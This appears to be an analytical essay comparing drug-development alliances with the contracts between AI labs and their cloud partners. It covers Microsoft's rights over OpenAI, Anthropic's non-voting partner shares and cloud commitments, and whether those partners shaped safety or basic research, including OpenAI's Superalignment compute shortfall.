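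Lilly returned the rights to Repligen, which makes it less likely that Lilly was trying to keep a rival off the market. But Repligen was so short of cash that Lilly could have returned them fairly safely even if that had been its aim.

A company can stop a drug by buying the rights to it, without buying the whole firm. In 2013 Questcor, which sold the only drug of its kind in the US, bought the US development rights to a potential competitor, Synacthen, and did not develop it. This led to an antitrust complaint. One case doesn't show how common this is in alliances. It may be rarer than in acquisitions, because many alliance contracts provide for the return of rights.

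Drug companies may also avoid outsourcing this kind of work in the first place. In *The Organization of Innovation*, Jungbauer, Nicholson and colleagues (2025) argue that a company with profitable products has a reason to develop related ones in-house, where it can control how closely they compete with what it already sells.

### Labs with nothing else to work on

A lab that decides alone may make the opposite mistake. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, studied 235 cancer drug candidates that entered trials between 1990 and 2002, comparing established companies with smaller, "early-stage" firms that had never brought a drug to market and often had only one or two in development.

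If a small firm stops its only drug, it must close or start again with something else, and its managers may lose their jobs or the value of what they know. Suppose a Phase II trial costs 20, success is worth 100, and the firm could instead sell the unfinished drug for 5. The trial is worth running if the chance of success is at least 25%. If continuing is also worth 10 to the managers personally, they will run it if the chance is at least 15%.

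A shortage of cash limits this. Outside investors who had to pay the full 20 would require at least a 20% chance of success. A firm with 5 or more of its own needs at most 15 from them, so its managers can go ahead at 15%. Guedj and Scharfstein therefore expected small firms with plenty of cash to be the worst at stopping, and found that they were.

| | Established companies | All early-stage firms | Early-stage firms with large cash reserves |
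|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs that moved from Phase I to Phase II | 45.3% | 61.4% | 75.6% |
| Phase II patients whose tumours shrank | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Phase II drugs that moved to Phase III | 34.9% | 13.6% | 3.2% |
| Drugs reaching Phase III, per 100 that began Phase I | 16 | 8 | 2 |

(The last row multiplies the first and third.)

The last row suggests that reluctance to stop doesn't fully explain the small firms' results. If they had started with equally good drugs and merely stopped fewer of them, at least as many should have reached Phase III, because they would have kept every drug that an established company would have kept. Only half as many did. The small firms' drugs were probably weaker to begin with, or the firms had more trouble running and paying for large trials.

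*A Breath of Fresh Air?* (Arora, Gambardella and colleagues, 2009) gives some support to the first possibility. It analysed more than 3,000 projects and found that established companies developed more successful drugs than new biotech firms did, even after allowing for how selective each company was about starting trials.

Weaker drugs don't easily explain why the small firms with the most cash were also the most willing to continue development, so I think Guedj and Scharfstein's explanation still accounts for part of the gap. But the figure for those firms' progress to Phase III is uncertain because it rests on one success in 31 trials.

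### Do partners stop too soon?

Large drug companies continued drug projects from alliances with smaller firms more readily than their own, and the alliance projects succeeded less often, according to Guedj's 2005 doctoral thesis, *The effects of integration and organization on investment decisions and performance*. Guedj followed 4,057 drug candidates at 40 large companies between 1984 and 2001, including 447 from alliances with the smaller firms that had discovered them. The result is surprising because a partner with many other projects should find it easier to stop a lab's weak drug.

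Guedj attributes this to rigid contracts. A company can quickly move its own scientists and money to a better project, but it may have promised a lab several years of funding. Spending on alliance projects also depended less on the company's cash flow and on what else it was developing. Alliances therefore seem to give a lab's project some protection if the partner changes its mind, although Repligen didn't get that protection. They also seem to keep some weak drugs in development.

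The lower success rate alone wouldn't prove that partners made poor decisions, because drugs from small firms may be weaker on average. But if those drugs were weaker, the partners should have stopped more of them than they did. Labs also don't seem to have licensed out their worst drugs. Arora and colleagues found that drugs licensed before human trials were as likely to succeed as those the same labs kept.

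Other researchers disagree about success rates. *Firm Boundaries, Technological Relevance, and the Rate of Project Development* (2005), which covers 2,114 projects, found that alliances made success more likely. But it also found that drugs that eventually failed took longer to fail in an alliance, which fits Guedj's account of partners being slow to stop projects.

Large companies can be slow to stop their own projects too. *Excess Commitment in R&D* (Guenzel and Liu, 2024) examined more than 10,000 clinical trial projects at US companies. On average, a phase finished nearly a year late. A delay one standard deviation longer than average was associated with a chance of termination about 4 percentage points lower, compared with a usual rate of 31%. One would expect a long delay to make a company more likely to give up, or at least no less likely.

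Delay was unrelated to expected sales or to several independent measures of quality, so the delayed drugs do not appear to have been better ones that deserved more patience. Guenzel and Liu also found much the same effect for delays that arose because the hospitals running a trial had become busier with other trials, which has little to do with the drug.

The effect was twice as strong when the same chief executive was in charge at the start and end of the phase, and stronger when the chief executive's wealth depended more on the share price. Both findings suggest that people were defending their earlier decisions. Sticking with delayed drugs also held back new research, since companies that did so started fewer new projects, especially in other diseases.

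However, persistence had some benefits for patients. It made companies more likely to bring drugs for neglected diseases to market, and Guenzel and Liu found no clear increase in harmful side effects among the drugs that only just got through.

### Investors who drop early research

Investors who have no right to sell the research can also create pressure to abandon it. Venture capital funds buy shares in young companies and aim to sell them at a profit some years later. Li and colleagues studied how these funds affect which projects biotech startups choose. In their sample, 160 startups went public. By then, they had on average begun more than 12 projects each, dropped over a third of them, and taken only one as far as Phase 2.

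Funds that own shares in only a few companies tend to be more involved in those companies and to sit on more boards. Startups with such investors moved their drugs through trials more slowly and were more likely to cite "pipeline priority" when they dropped a project. They were no more likely to cite a lack of funding, so the differences don't seem to be simply because their investors had less money.

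These funds may choose weaker startups, so Li and colleagues checked for this using a change unrelated to drugs. State pension funds, which supply much venture money, adopted environmental investment rules at different times, and this pushed some venture funds to spread their money over more companies. Startups already in those funds' portfolios then made faster progress.

The harm appeared only in projects that hadn't got beyond Phase 1 and were for diseases where reaching Phase 3 usually takes more than about eight years. Li and colleagues think this is because a fund may have to sell its shares at a poor price before such a project has produced convincing evidence. In later trials, closer involvement by investors seemed to help.

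A lab funded only by shareholders may therefore drop early research, as a lab with a partner might. A partner that intends to sell the drug for twenty years could even be more patient than a venture fund, although these studies did not compare the two directly.

### When stopping is a mistake

The studies suggest that partners more often continue a lab's weak drug for too long than drop a good one to protect their own sales. But researchers are more likely to detect the first mistake, because a bad drug eventually fails in a trial, while usually nobody finds out that an abandoned drug was good. The two mistakes could therefore be closer in frequency than they appear.

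A partner's decision to abandon research is most likely to be sound when the results are bad. In those cases, a partner with other projects can be a useful check on a lab that has only one. Private interest is clearest as a motive when the project overlaps with the partner's own product, but the best estimate is that it decides the outcome in only a small share of acquisitions, and nobody has a comparable figure for licences.

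Changed priorities fall somewhere between the two. Lilly could have been right that its money would do more good elsewhere, and the antibody could still have been worth developing. A partner ranks a project against everything else it might do, so its decision to stop shows only that the project ranked too low for that company. The research is lost if no one else can take it up. Repligen had the rights, the data and patients already enrolled, but it lacked the money to continue.

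## What rights do partners hold over OpenAI and Anthropic?

Microsoft has a licence to use and sell OpenAI's models and products until 2032, which was exclusive until April 2026. OpenAI also pays Microsoft 20% of revenue until 2030, up to a limit. Anthropic sells its Claude models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. None of the terms these companies have published lets a partner choose a lab's research projects. But OpenAI and Microsoft have mostly published summaries, and Anthropic has blacked out many of the figures in its contracts.

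### Microsoft's exclusive rights over OpenAI

Microsoft wanted OpenAI to be more than a large customer for its data centres. Before the two companies' first big deal, Microsoft executives discussed by email whether OpenAI might go to Amazon instead. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI was treating the company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" (the chips that run AI models), which didn't interest Microsoft at all, according to GeekWire.

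In July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for commercializing new technology. Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so OpenAI would rent its computing power from Microsoft's Azure service. The companies extended the arrangement in January 2023 with a much larger investment. Azure would run all of OpenAI's work, including its research, and Microsoft would build OpenAI's models into its own products. In planning documents from early 2023, Microsoft targeted a $92 billion return on an investment of about $13 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

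Microsoft's exclusive rights would last only until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). The 2019 contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*. The contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft.

The AGI clause gave the lab a way to leave the deal, whereas in a drug alliance the partner usually has that right. Because OpenAI itself would declare that it had reached AGI, it had a financial reason to aim for a very general system and to declare success early, while Microsoft had a reason to dispute the declaration. The definition of AGI left plenty of room for dispute because there is no agreed way to measure "most economically valuable work".

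### The agreements of October 2025 and April 2026

Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their contract in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. After the change, Microsoft held about 27% of the shares, worth roughly $135 billion, according to OpenAI (2025). The two companies amended the contract again six months later.

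| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until an expert panel verifies AGI, or through 2030 at the latest | Not mentioned |
| Where OpenAI may sell | API on Azure only, with an exception for US national security customers; other products on any cloud | All products on any cloud, but normally on Azure first |
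| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20% of revenue until the panel verifies AGI | 20% of revenue through 2030, with a cap on the total |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A revenue share | None |
| OpenAI's use of Azure | A further $250 billion of purchases, but Microsoft loses its right of first refusal on new computing work | Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner |

(The API is the interface through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own software.)

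The October agreement also loosened restrictions on OpenAI. It could now develop some products with other companies and release open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) that met certain capability criteria. The announcement's wording suggests that the earlier contract had limited such releases, in which case Microsoft's rights had affected what OpenAI could give away as well as what it could sell.

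Microsoft became free to pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared AGI, it had to stay within limits on computing power. OpenAI said these limits were far above the amount developers then used to train leading models.

The new expert panel made it harder for OpenAI to end Microsoft's rights by declaring that it had achieved AGI. In February 2026, the companies said jointly that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed, according to Simon Willison's history of the clause on his weblog. Two months later, they made OpenAI's payments independent of its technical progress. Microsoft gave up exclusivity but no longer risked losing its revenue share if OpenAI declared AGI.

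### The right to confidential research methods

The October agreement treated research separately from models and products. It defined research as the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models and systems, along with models meant only for research or internal use. The longer licence covered Microsoft's rights to the architecture (the design of a neural network) and weights (the numbers it learns in training) of other models.

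Suppose OpenAI trains one model to sell and another purely to study how models learn. Under the October terms, Microsoft had rights to the first model through 2032. Its rights to the research model would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI.

Few drug partners get as much as Microsoft got from OpenAI. Lerner and Malmendier found that only 11% of biotech contracts let the partner end the alliance at will and take broad rights to the technology. Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's methods while the partnership continued, so it didn't have to leave to obtain them.

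These rights could affect OpenAI's choice of research in two opposite ways. A lab that shares only its product income has a reason to favour exploratory research, but less of one if its partner can use that research too. But a partner that can use the lab's methods also benefits from exploratory research, so it has less reason to object to it. The clause does not let Microsoft decide what OpenAI studies.

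It is unclear whether this clause survived April 2026. Microsoft's joint announcement with OpenAI describes a licence to "models and products" and doesn't mention research. Amendments normally leave in force whatever they don't change, so the right may well continue. But the companies presented the announcement as an outline of a simplified partnership, so they may have dropped the clause. If it survived, they haven't said whether the expert panel can still end it before 2030.

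Nothing else seems to have changed in July. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported late that month that the companies had revised their partnership "again", but all the new terms in the article were already in the April announcement. The article is probably a late report of that agreement.

### What Microsoft earns from OpenAI

OpenAI sells its own products and, unlike a drug lab, pays its partner, Microsoft, a share of the revenue. The rate stayed at 20% in April, but the companies have not disclosed the cap on these payments, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*.

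The cap could strongly affect OpenAI's incentives. Suppose it is $100 billion, an invented figure, which OpenAI would reach after earning $500 billion. If OpenAI is certain to earn more than that by the end of 2030, extra sales wouldn't change what it owes, so the revenue share gives it no reason to prefer one kind of research to another. If it expects to earn less, it has a mild reason to favour research that brings in revenue after 2030, because it gives up 20 cents of each dollar it earns in 2030 but nothing from a dollar it earns in 2031.

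Microsoft also earns money from OpenAI as a supplier. In the year to June 2026, it received $24.1 billion through its commercial agreements with OpenAI, including the revenue share, according to the Chinese business news site Yicai (Lu, 2026). *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that it received $10 billion in the following quarter, about 11% of its total revenue and more than it made from Xbox. These totals don't separate the revenue share from sales of computing power.

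A partner that sells computing power can profit from research that never becomes a product. If OpenAI spends $1 billion on Azure to train an experimental model and then abandons it, Microsoft has still made the sale, whereas a drug company that pays for a lab's failed experiment loses the money. As a supplier, Microsoft therefore has a reason to welcome research that needs a lot of computing power, including basic research. It earns much less from research that relies on people thinking or on small experiments.

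### Shares without votes at Anthropic

Anthropic's partners own a large part of the company but have almost no votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October to sell shares to the public, its non-voting Class N stock belongs mainly to "strategic business partners". Each share generally becomes an ordinary voting share if the partner sells it to an unrelated buyer.

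Anthropic's co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a company they own. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the directors, and its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic did not change the Class N terms in its third amendment to the prospectus, on 17 November. Ciba-Geigy, by contrast, controlled both ALZA's votes and its board.

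Amazon would own 14.7% of Anthropic after the IPO and Google 13.7%, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Amazon also holds convertible notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares. Converting them all would raise its stake to 23.8%. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other suppliers together agreed to buy a further $26 billion of non-voting stock.

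Anthropic's agreements cap Amazon's stake at 12% and Google's at 14.99%. But Zinner (2026) explains in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that each investor can waive its own cap. Amazon presumably did so, since it holds 14.7%. Caps that investors can lift whenever they like don't protect Anthropic much, so the investors' lack of voting rights is the more important safeguard.

Amazon's shares give it a strong interest in what Anthropic does, even without votes. Its early investments, beginning in 2023, totaled about $8 billion. Amazon valued its holding at roughly $74 billion in a filing last April (Fortune, 2026) and at $238.7 billion by the end of September (*Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The second figure is more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon over ten years, so Amazon probably has more to gain from a rise in Anthropic's value than from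 any single product it sells. If Amazon pressed Anthropic to put products first, it would be hard to tell whether it was acting as a seller of Claude or as a shareholder.

### Money that depends on revenue and chips

Google and Amazon have both promised Anthropic money that resembles a drug partner's milestone payments. In March 2026, Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting shares and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. Access to this money depends on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months and on conditions in certain computing contracts with other companies. If Anthropic misses a revenue target, Google can defer the funding tied to it. Anthropic says it has exceeded such targets in the past. It had drawn none of the money by the end of June.

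Google could also buy $10 billion of Class N stock at the public offering price, which would reduce the conditional funding, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026). Google has since committed to a purchase of that size. This probably uses up the option, which would leave only $10 billion subject to the conditions.

Amazon bought about $5 billion of non-voting Anthropic shares in April and promised up to $15 billion more. Anthropic can access the additional money in $5 billion steps as it reaches milestones for computing capacity under its contracts with Amazon.

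Google's funding for Anthropic depends partly on sales, while Amazon's depends on how much computing capacity is in place. Amazon's condition is closer to paying a biotech firm when a trial starts, because neither requires a successful result. Anthropic could use the capacity for basic research, safety research or serving customers, and the condition alone gives it no reason to prefer any of them.

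Neither condition puts much pressure on Anthropic now. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Even before Google's share purchase, the two promises were worth at most $35 billion, about a quarter of that amount. Google's condition would matter more if Anthropic's revenue fell, because Google could then withhold money when Anthropic needed it most.

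Amazon can also recover its older loans to Anthropic by keeping money it owes the company under certain commercial agreements. It has little reason to do this while it can exchange the loans for shares at $2.09 or $5.05 each, since Anthropic expected to sell its shares to the public for $70–78. The right to keep the money would become useful if the share price collapsed.

### $276 billion of cloud spending

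Anthropic has promised to spend at least $276.2 billion with its three cloud partners, whether or not it uses the capacity. Its amended filing of 2 November gives these minimums:

| Partner | Minimum spending | Period | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
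| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | After a serious breach by Microsoft, or for capacity it hasn't delivered |

Anthropic's minimum spending commitment to Google had been about $114.5 billion in the October version. If Anthropic spends less with Google or Amazon than it promised, it must pay most or all of the difference.

Sean calculates that the three contracts average about $34 billion a year. That is half of what Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. In that quarter, it spent 58% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure. A lab with expenses this large has to keep selling, regardless of what it would prefer to study.

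This pressure would exist even if none of the three companies had the right to sell Claude. Anthropic also rents capacity from SpaceXAI under agreements worth up to $120.5 billion, which either side can end on 90 days' notice after the initial periods run out in early 2027. If its revenue fell, Anthropic could leave those agreements more easily than its minimum spending commitments to the cloud partners. The length of a spending commitment and the difficulty of leaving it may constrain a lab's research more than who sells the model.

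Some of Anthropic's financing can pay only for computing. The chipmaker Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to cover the rent on Broadcom's own equipment, and Anthropic can't take any of the money in cash. Interest is normally 9% a year (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Anthropic can use the equipment for any kind of research but can't use the loan to hire researchers.

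### Selling Claude through the cloud companies

The partners have quickly become more important to Anthropic's sales. Cloud marketplaces, where businesses buy software through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). That was about $7.8 billion of the $16.3 billion total for those six months.

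No single partner controls cloud sales of Claude. It is available on all three of the largest clouds, with Amazon as Anthropic's "primary cloud provider and training partner", according to a funding announcement on the website of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. If one partner stopped selling Claude, many customers could presumably buy it from another, or from Anthropic directly. A lab whose partner has an exclusive licence doesn't have these alternatives.

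But the partners could influence Anthropic even without exclusive rights. If a cloud company's salespeople report that banks want a certain feature, and nearly half of Anthropic's income comes through cloud companies, Anthropic has good reason to build it. Customers who buy directly would probably ask for much the same thing, so the partner's rights matter only to the extent that Anthropic gives the request more weight because the partner controls access to customers.

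The published contracts don't show what cloud providers receive for selling Claude. Rijo describes 33 exhibits attached to the October prospectus, including financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, a chip lease and two office leases. His list includes no contract for selling Claude through a cloud marketplace. Any promise about release dates, new features or advance access to models would probably be in such a contract.

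Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the contracts it did publish. The hidden details include the revenue targets for Google's funding, the units of capacity for Amazon's funding, chip prices and several prices at which loans convert into shares. US rules allow a company to omit such details if it treats them as private or confidential and considers them immaterial to investors. Without the revenue targets, outsiders can't judge whether a delayed launch would cost Anthropic any of Google's funding.

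The partners' lack of votes also makes them less visible in the prospectus. Its sections on major shareholders and related parties cover holders of voting shares. As Cape Fear Advisors points out, that excludes Amazon and Google, even though they are among Anthropic's largest owners and suppliers.

### AI partnerships beside drug alliances

US regulators have seen more of these contracts than the public has. In January 2025, staff of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. The study used documents the agency demanded from the companies, and covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

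The staff found that the cloud companies generally received shares and some rights to revenue. They also had, to varying degrees, rights to exclusivity, consultation and some control over the lab. The labs had to spend much of the money they received from a partner on that partner's cloud, and the two sides shared technical and business information. The staff worried that these terms would make it harder for labs to change partners and give the cloud companies sensitive information that their competitors lacked.

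The report describes the partnerships before the changes of 2025 and 2026, so some of the control and exclusivity it found may no longer exist. It also shows that the companies had agreed to consultation and control rights that they hardly mentioned in their announcements. If a later announcement doesn't mention such rights, that is therefore weak evidence that the partner doesn't have them.

| Right | OpenAI | Anthropic | Nearest equivalent in a drug alliance |
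|---|---|---|---|
| Selling the results | Microsoft, non-exclusively, through 2032 | Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude | A licence, usually exclusive and for one field |
| Using research methods | Microsoft, from October 2025; current status unclear | None disclosed | Broad rights to the lab's technology |
| Share of sales | OpenAI pays Microsoft 20%, with a cap | Marketplace terms not disclosed | A royalty, but the partner pays it to the lab |
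| Conditional funding | None in the 2025 and 2026 announcements | Google's depends partly on revenue, Amazon's on computing capacity | Milestone payments |
| Buying from the partner | A further $250 billion of Azure services, agreed in October 2025 | At least $276.2 billion from three partners | No close equivalent |
| Shares | Microsoft held about 27% in October 2025 | Amazon and Google, without votes | A minority stake, sometimes with a board seat |
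| Choosing research projects | None disclosed | None disclosed | A final say on the joint research plan, in some contracts |

The labs' purchases of computing power matter most for the comparison with drug alliances, because they return much of a cloud company's investment, often within a few years. A drug company gets nothing back from the research it funds unless a drug works. The cloud company can therefore be more patient about the lab's products, although it still wants the lab to earn enough to pay its bills.

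### One model for many products

A drug lab can usually do research outside the field it has licensed to its partner. AI labs, however, build general models that can write software, answer medical questions and handle customer complaints, so a licence to OpenAI's "models and products" covers nearly everything the company sells. The October agreement excluded consumer hardware, but a lab can't easily exclude part of a language model the way Septerna can keep a receptor out of its deal with Novo Nordisk.

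The breadth of the licence could strengthen the partner's influence, because the lab has no other partner to turn to, but it could also make that influence less harmful. By Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning, a partner that profits from only one product has no reason to care about the other work that product displaces. Microsoft has a licence to all of OpenAI's models, a share of its total revenue and a large stake in the company, so it would lose money if OpenAI neglected research that would improve later models. It would lose much less if OpenAI neglected research that would never affect sales.

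Product work and research are also harder to separate when both depend on the same model. A drug company can ask a lab to spend 70% of its time on a named compound. But AI researchers who find a way to train a language model with half the computing power advance basic research and make every product cheaper. Product work and research therefore probably conflict less than in drug research, at least for discoveries of this kind. Labs must still choose how to use scarce chips, since they can't use the same chip to serve customers and run an experiment at the same time.

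Delaying a general model also affects more products than delaying a drug. A biotech firm that spends another six months on a side effect holds up one drug, while an AI lab that spends six weeks testing a new model for dangerous abilities holds up every product and partner waiting for that model. All of those partners then have a reason to want the test finished quickly, even though none has a right to make the lab hurry.

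A drug company with an exclusive licence can keep a drug off the market by doing nothing. Microsoft can decline to use an OpenAI model, but that doesn't keep the model off the market, because OpenAI can sell it directly and since April has been able to do so through any cloud provider.

### No approval before sale

US law has no general requirement that AI models pass a safety review before sale, so Anthropic can meet Google's revenue targets without one.

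Drug approval requires trials in standard phases, and databases also show when a company starts or stops each one. Guedj and others could use these records to ask whether partners kept weak projects going. AI labs have no standard phases, and outsiders often never learn that an internal project existed. A lab might drop a line of safety research because of a partner's wishes and leave no public trace. A lack of known cases is therefore weaker evidence that partners have no such influence at AI labs than it would be at biotech firms.

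### How quickly the labs gained bargaining power

A drug lab may wait ten years to learn whether its product works, and it needs money the whole time. AI labs have improved their position with partners much faster. Microsoft had exclusive rights over OpenAI in October 2025 and had lost them by the end of April 2026.

Having another partner seems to have helped OpenAI get better terms from Microsoft, much as biotech firms renegotiated when investors returned. In February 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement with Amazon, which said it planned to invest $50 billion. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Two months after the announcement, Microsoft and OpenAI amended their own agreement. In return, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share and secured the share it receives from OpenAI through 2030.

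Anthropic's value rose even more steeply. Amazon's older notes convert at a small fraction of the price Anthropic expected the public to pay in November 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a lab gives up ownership because it has no cash, which no longer describes Anthropic.

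An AI lab can also run short of computing capacity. By November, Anthropic had signed contracts for $895.4 billion of computing and infrastructure, far more than it could pay for from its savings. Only a few companies can supply capacity on that scale, and some of them also compete with Anthropic. Microsoft released seven AI models of its own in June 2026, and Google has long developed rival models. A supplier that is slow to deliver chips could hold back a lab's research even if it has no contractual right over that research.

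The partners have also reduced their dependence on any one lab. Microsoft has invested in Anthropic and added Claude to its Copilot assistant, and Amazon is backing both labs. A partner with two model suppliers can bargain harder with each, just as a lab with two partners can.

A lab could lose its bargaining power as quickly as it gained it. Suppose that in 2028 customers switch to cheaper models and Anthropic's revenue halves. Anthropic would still owe Google, Amazon and Microsoft their minimum payments, and Google could defer its remaining funding. To lower its bills, Anthropic might then have to offer its partners stronger rights, including rights over its research that they don't appear to have today.

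## Have partners' rights pushed AI labs away from safety or basic research?

No published document or reported testimony shows a partner using its rights to change what OpenAI or Anthropic studies. OpenAI gave its long-term safety team far less computing power than the team expected, and later moved resources from experimental research to ChatGPT. But the people who described these changes mostly blamed rivals, the need for revenue or OpenAI's own managers. Google DeepMind, which has no outside licence holder, has changed in some of the same ways.

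The strongest evidence against a partner would be a record that ties a research decision to one of the partner's rights, such as an email in which a manager cancels a study because Microsoft wants a model by March. Evidence that a lab's research changed soon after a partner gained or lost rights would also help, especially if rival labs didn't change at the same time. Resignations are weaker evidence because researchers who quit know that managers refused their requests but may not know whether a partner's wishes influenced the refusal.

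### OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than all humans combined. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". In May 2024, OpenAI closed the team and folded its work into the company's wider research (Goldman, 2024). Half a dozen people familiar with the team said it never received anything close to the promised compute (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*).

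OpenAI divided its computing power among teams every quarter, and researchers could request more in between. Managers routinely turned down Superalignment's extra requests, according to Kahn's sources. The sources said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. The team published an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source said the shortage of computing power held up its more ambitious ideas.

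One source said OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%, and the method matters a great deal. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and 300 a year later (these figures are invented). On the narrowest reading, the promise was 20% of the 2023 amount spread over four years, or 5 units a year, which is less than 2% of the later total. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team had received around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. If that is a share of all the computing power OpenAI had at the time, OpenAI might not have broken its promise on that reading.

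OpenAI later said in a letter that its commitment was to AI safety in general, not to one team. Neither this nor the narrow reading explains why managers kept refusing a team whose work the company had presented as vital.

Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage had worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a director, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon returned and Sutskever stopped working at the company, which left the team without anyone influential enough to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. In these accounts, Leike and Kahn's sources blamed products and management and did not mention Microsoft.

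Microsoft may have contributed indirectly. Azure was OpenAI's only cloud provider at the time, so OpenAI couldn't rent chips elsewhere when it ran short. But Microsoft's right was to supply computing power, not to sell models, and OpenAI's managers still chose which team didn't get chips.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work" as its models improved. They also said they would emphasize testing models already in development much more than theoretical ways to make future ones safe. One scientific argument for this is that researchers can check their ideas against real systems, but it also favours the safety research that a company with products can use soonest.

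By August 2024, nearly half of OpenAI's long-term safety staff had left, Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024). Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, said he no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders to handle artificial general intelligence responsibly. A lab can lose a line of research when the people doing it leave, even if nobody has decided to end it.

### Long-term research and ChatGPT

Basic research outside safety also seems to have become a lower priority at OpenAI. Ten current and former employees described the change to the Financial Times, in a story The Irish Times published as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). Researchers at OpenAI apply to senior executives for computing "credits". In the few months before the story, executives had often refused requests from people who didn't work on language models, or had given them too little to test whether an idea worked.

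The employees mainly blamed competition. In December 2025 Altman had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's models in independent tests. One former employee said that companies in such an expensive race tend to stick to what they know best. According to the story, OpenAI also needed to show investors enough revenue to justify its $500 billion valuation. Microsoft was one of those investors, but the story doesn't single it out.

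Some product teams had the same complaint as the researchers. Those working on Sora and DALL-E, which generate video and images, felt neglected because managers considered their work less relevant to ChatGPT. OpenAI was therefore concentrating on one technology more than replacing research with products. A partner with a licence to all of OpenAI's products would have had no obvious reason to want this focus.

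The most senior person to leave over the change was Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research who had led the development of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. He wanted to study how a model could keep learning without forgetting earlier knowledge. People close to him said that OpenAI's leaders rejected his requests for staff and computing power, and that this ended in a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought the existing design of language models was more promising. If so, this was partly an ordinary disagreement about which research to fund, which also happens in universities.

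Two other departures had less to do with computing power. Andrea Vallone, who led safety research on how ChatGPT responds to users in distress, left for Anthropic. People familiar with her exit said OpenAI had given her the "impossible" task of protecting the mental health of users who were growing attached to the chatbot. The economist Tom Cunningham left in September 2025, complaining in a farewell message of "growing tension between conducting rigorous analysis" and promoting the company, according to TechBriefly (2026). He objected more to pressure on the findings than to pressure on the choice of subject.

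OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, rejected the employees' account. He said that long-term, foundational research still took up most of the company's computing power and investment, and that hundreds of projects explored questions beyond any single product. Both accounts could be right, because a lab might spend most of its computing power on long-term research into language models and still leave too little for other research. Without a breakdown of the spending, outsiders can't tell how much of Chen's total is basic research.

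When chips are scarce, basic research competes with other work for them, even at labs whose managers value it. Fortune (2026) reported in January that established labs often complain that they lack the capacity to do speculative research, train new models and serve their customers all at once. Every new ChatGPT user adds to the shortage, whether they came through Microsoft or directly to OpenAI.

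### What witnesses said in *Musk v. OpenAI*

Elon Musk's lawsuit accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. It went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Because Microsoft was a defendant, Musk's lawyers had a strong reason to look for an example of it redirecting OpenAI's research. Reporters described no such example in the testimony, but a long trial produces far more evidence than they can describe.

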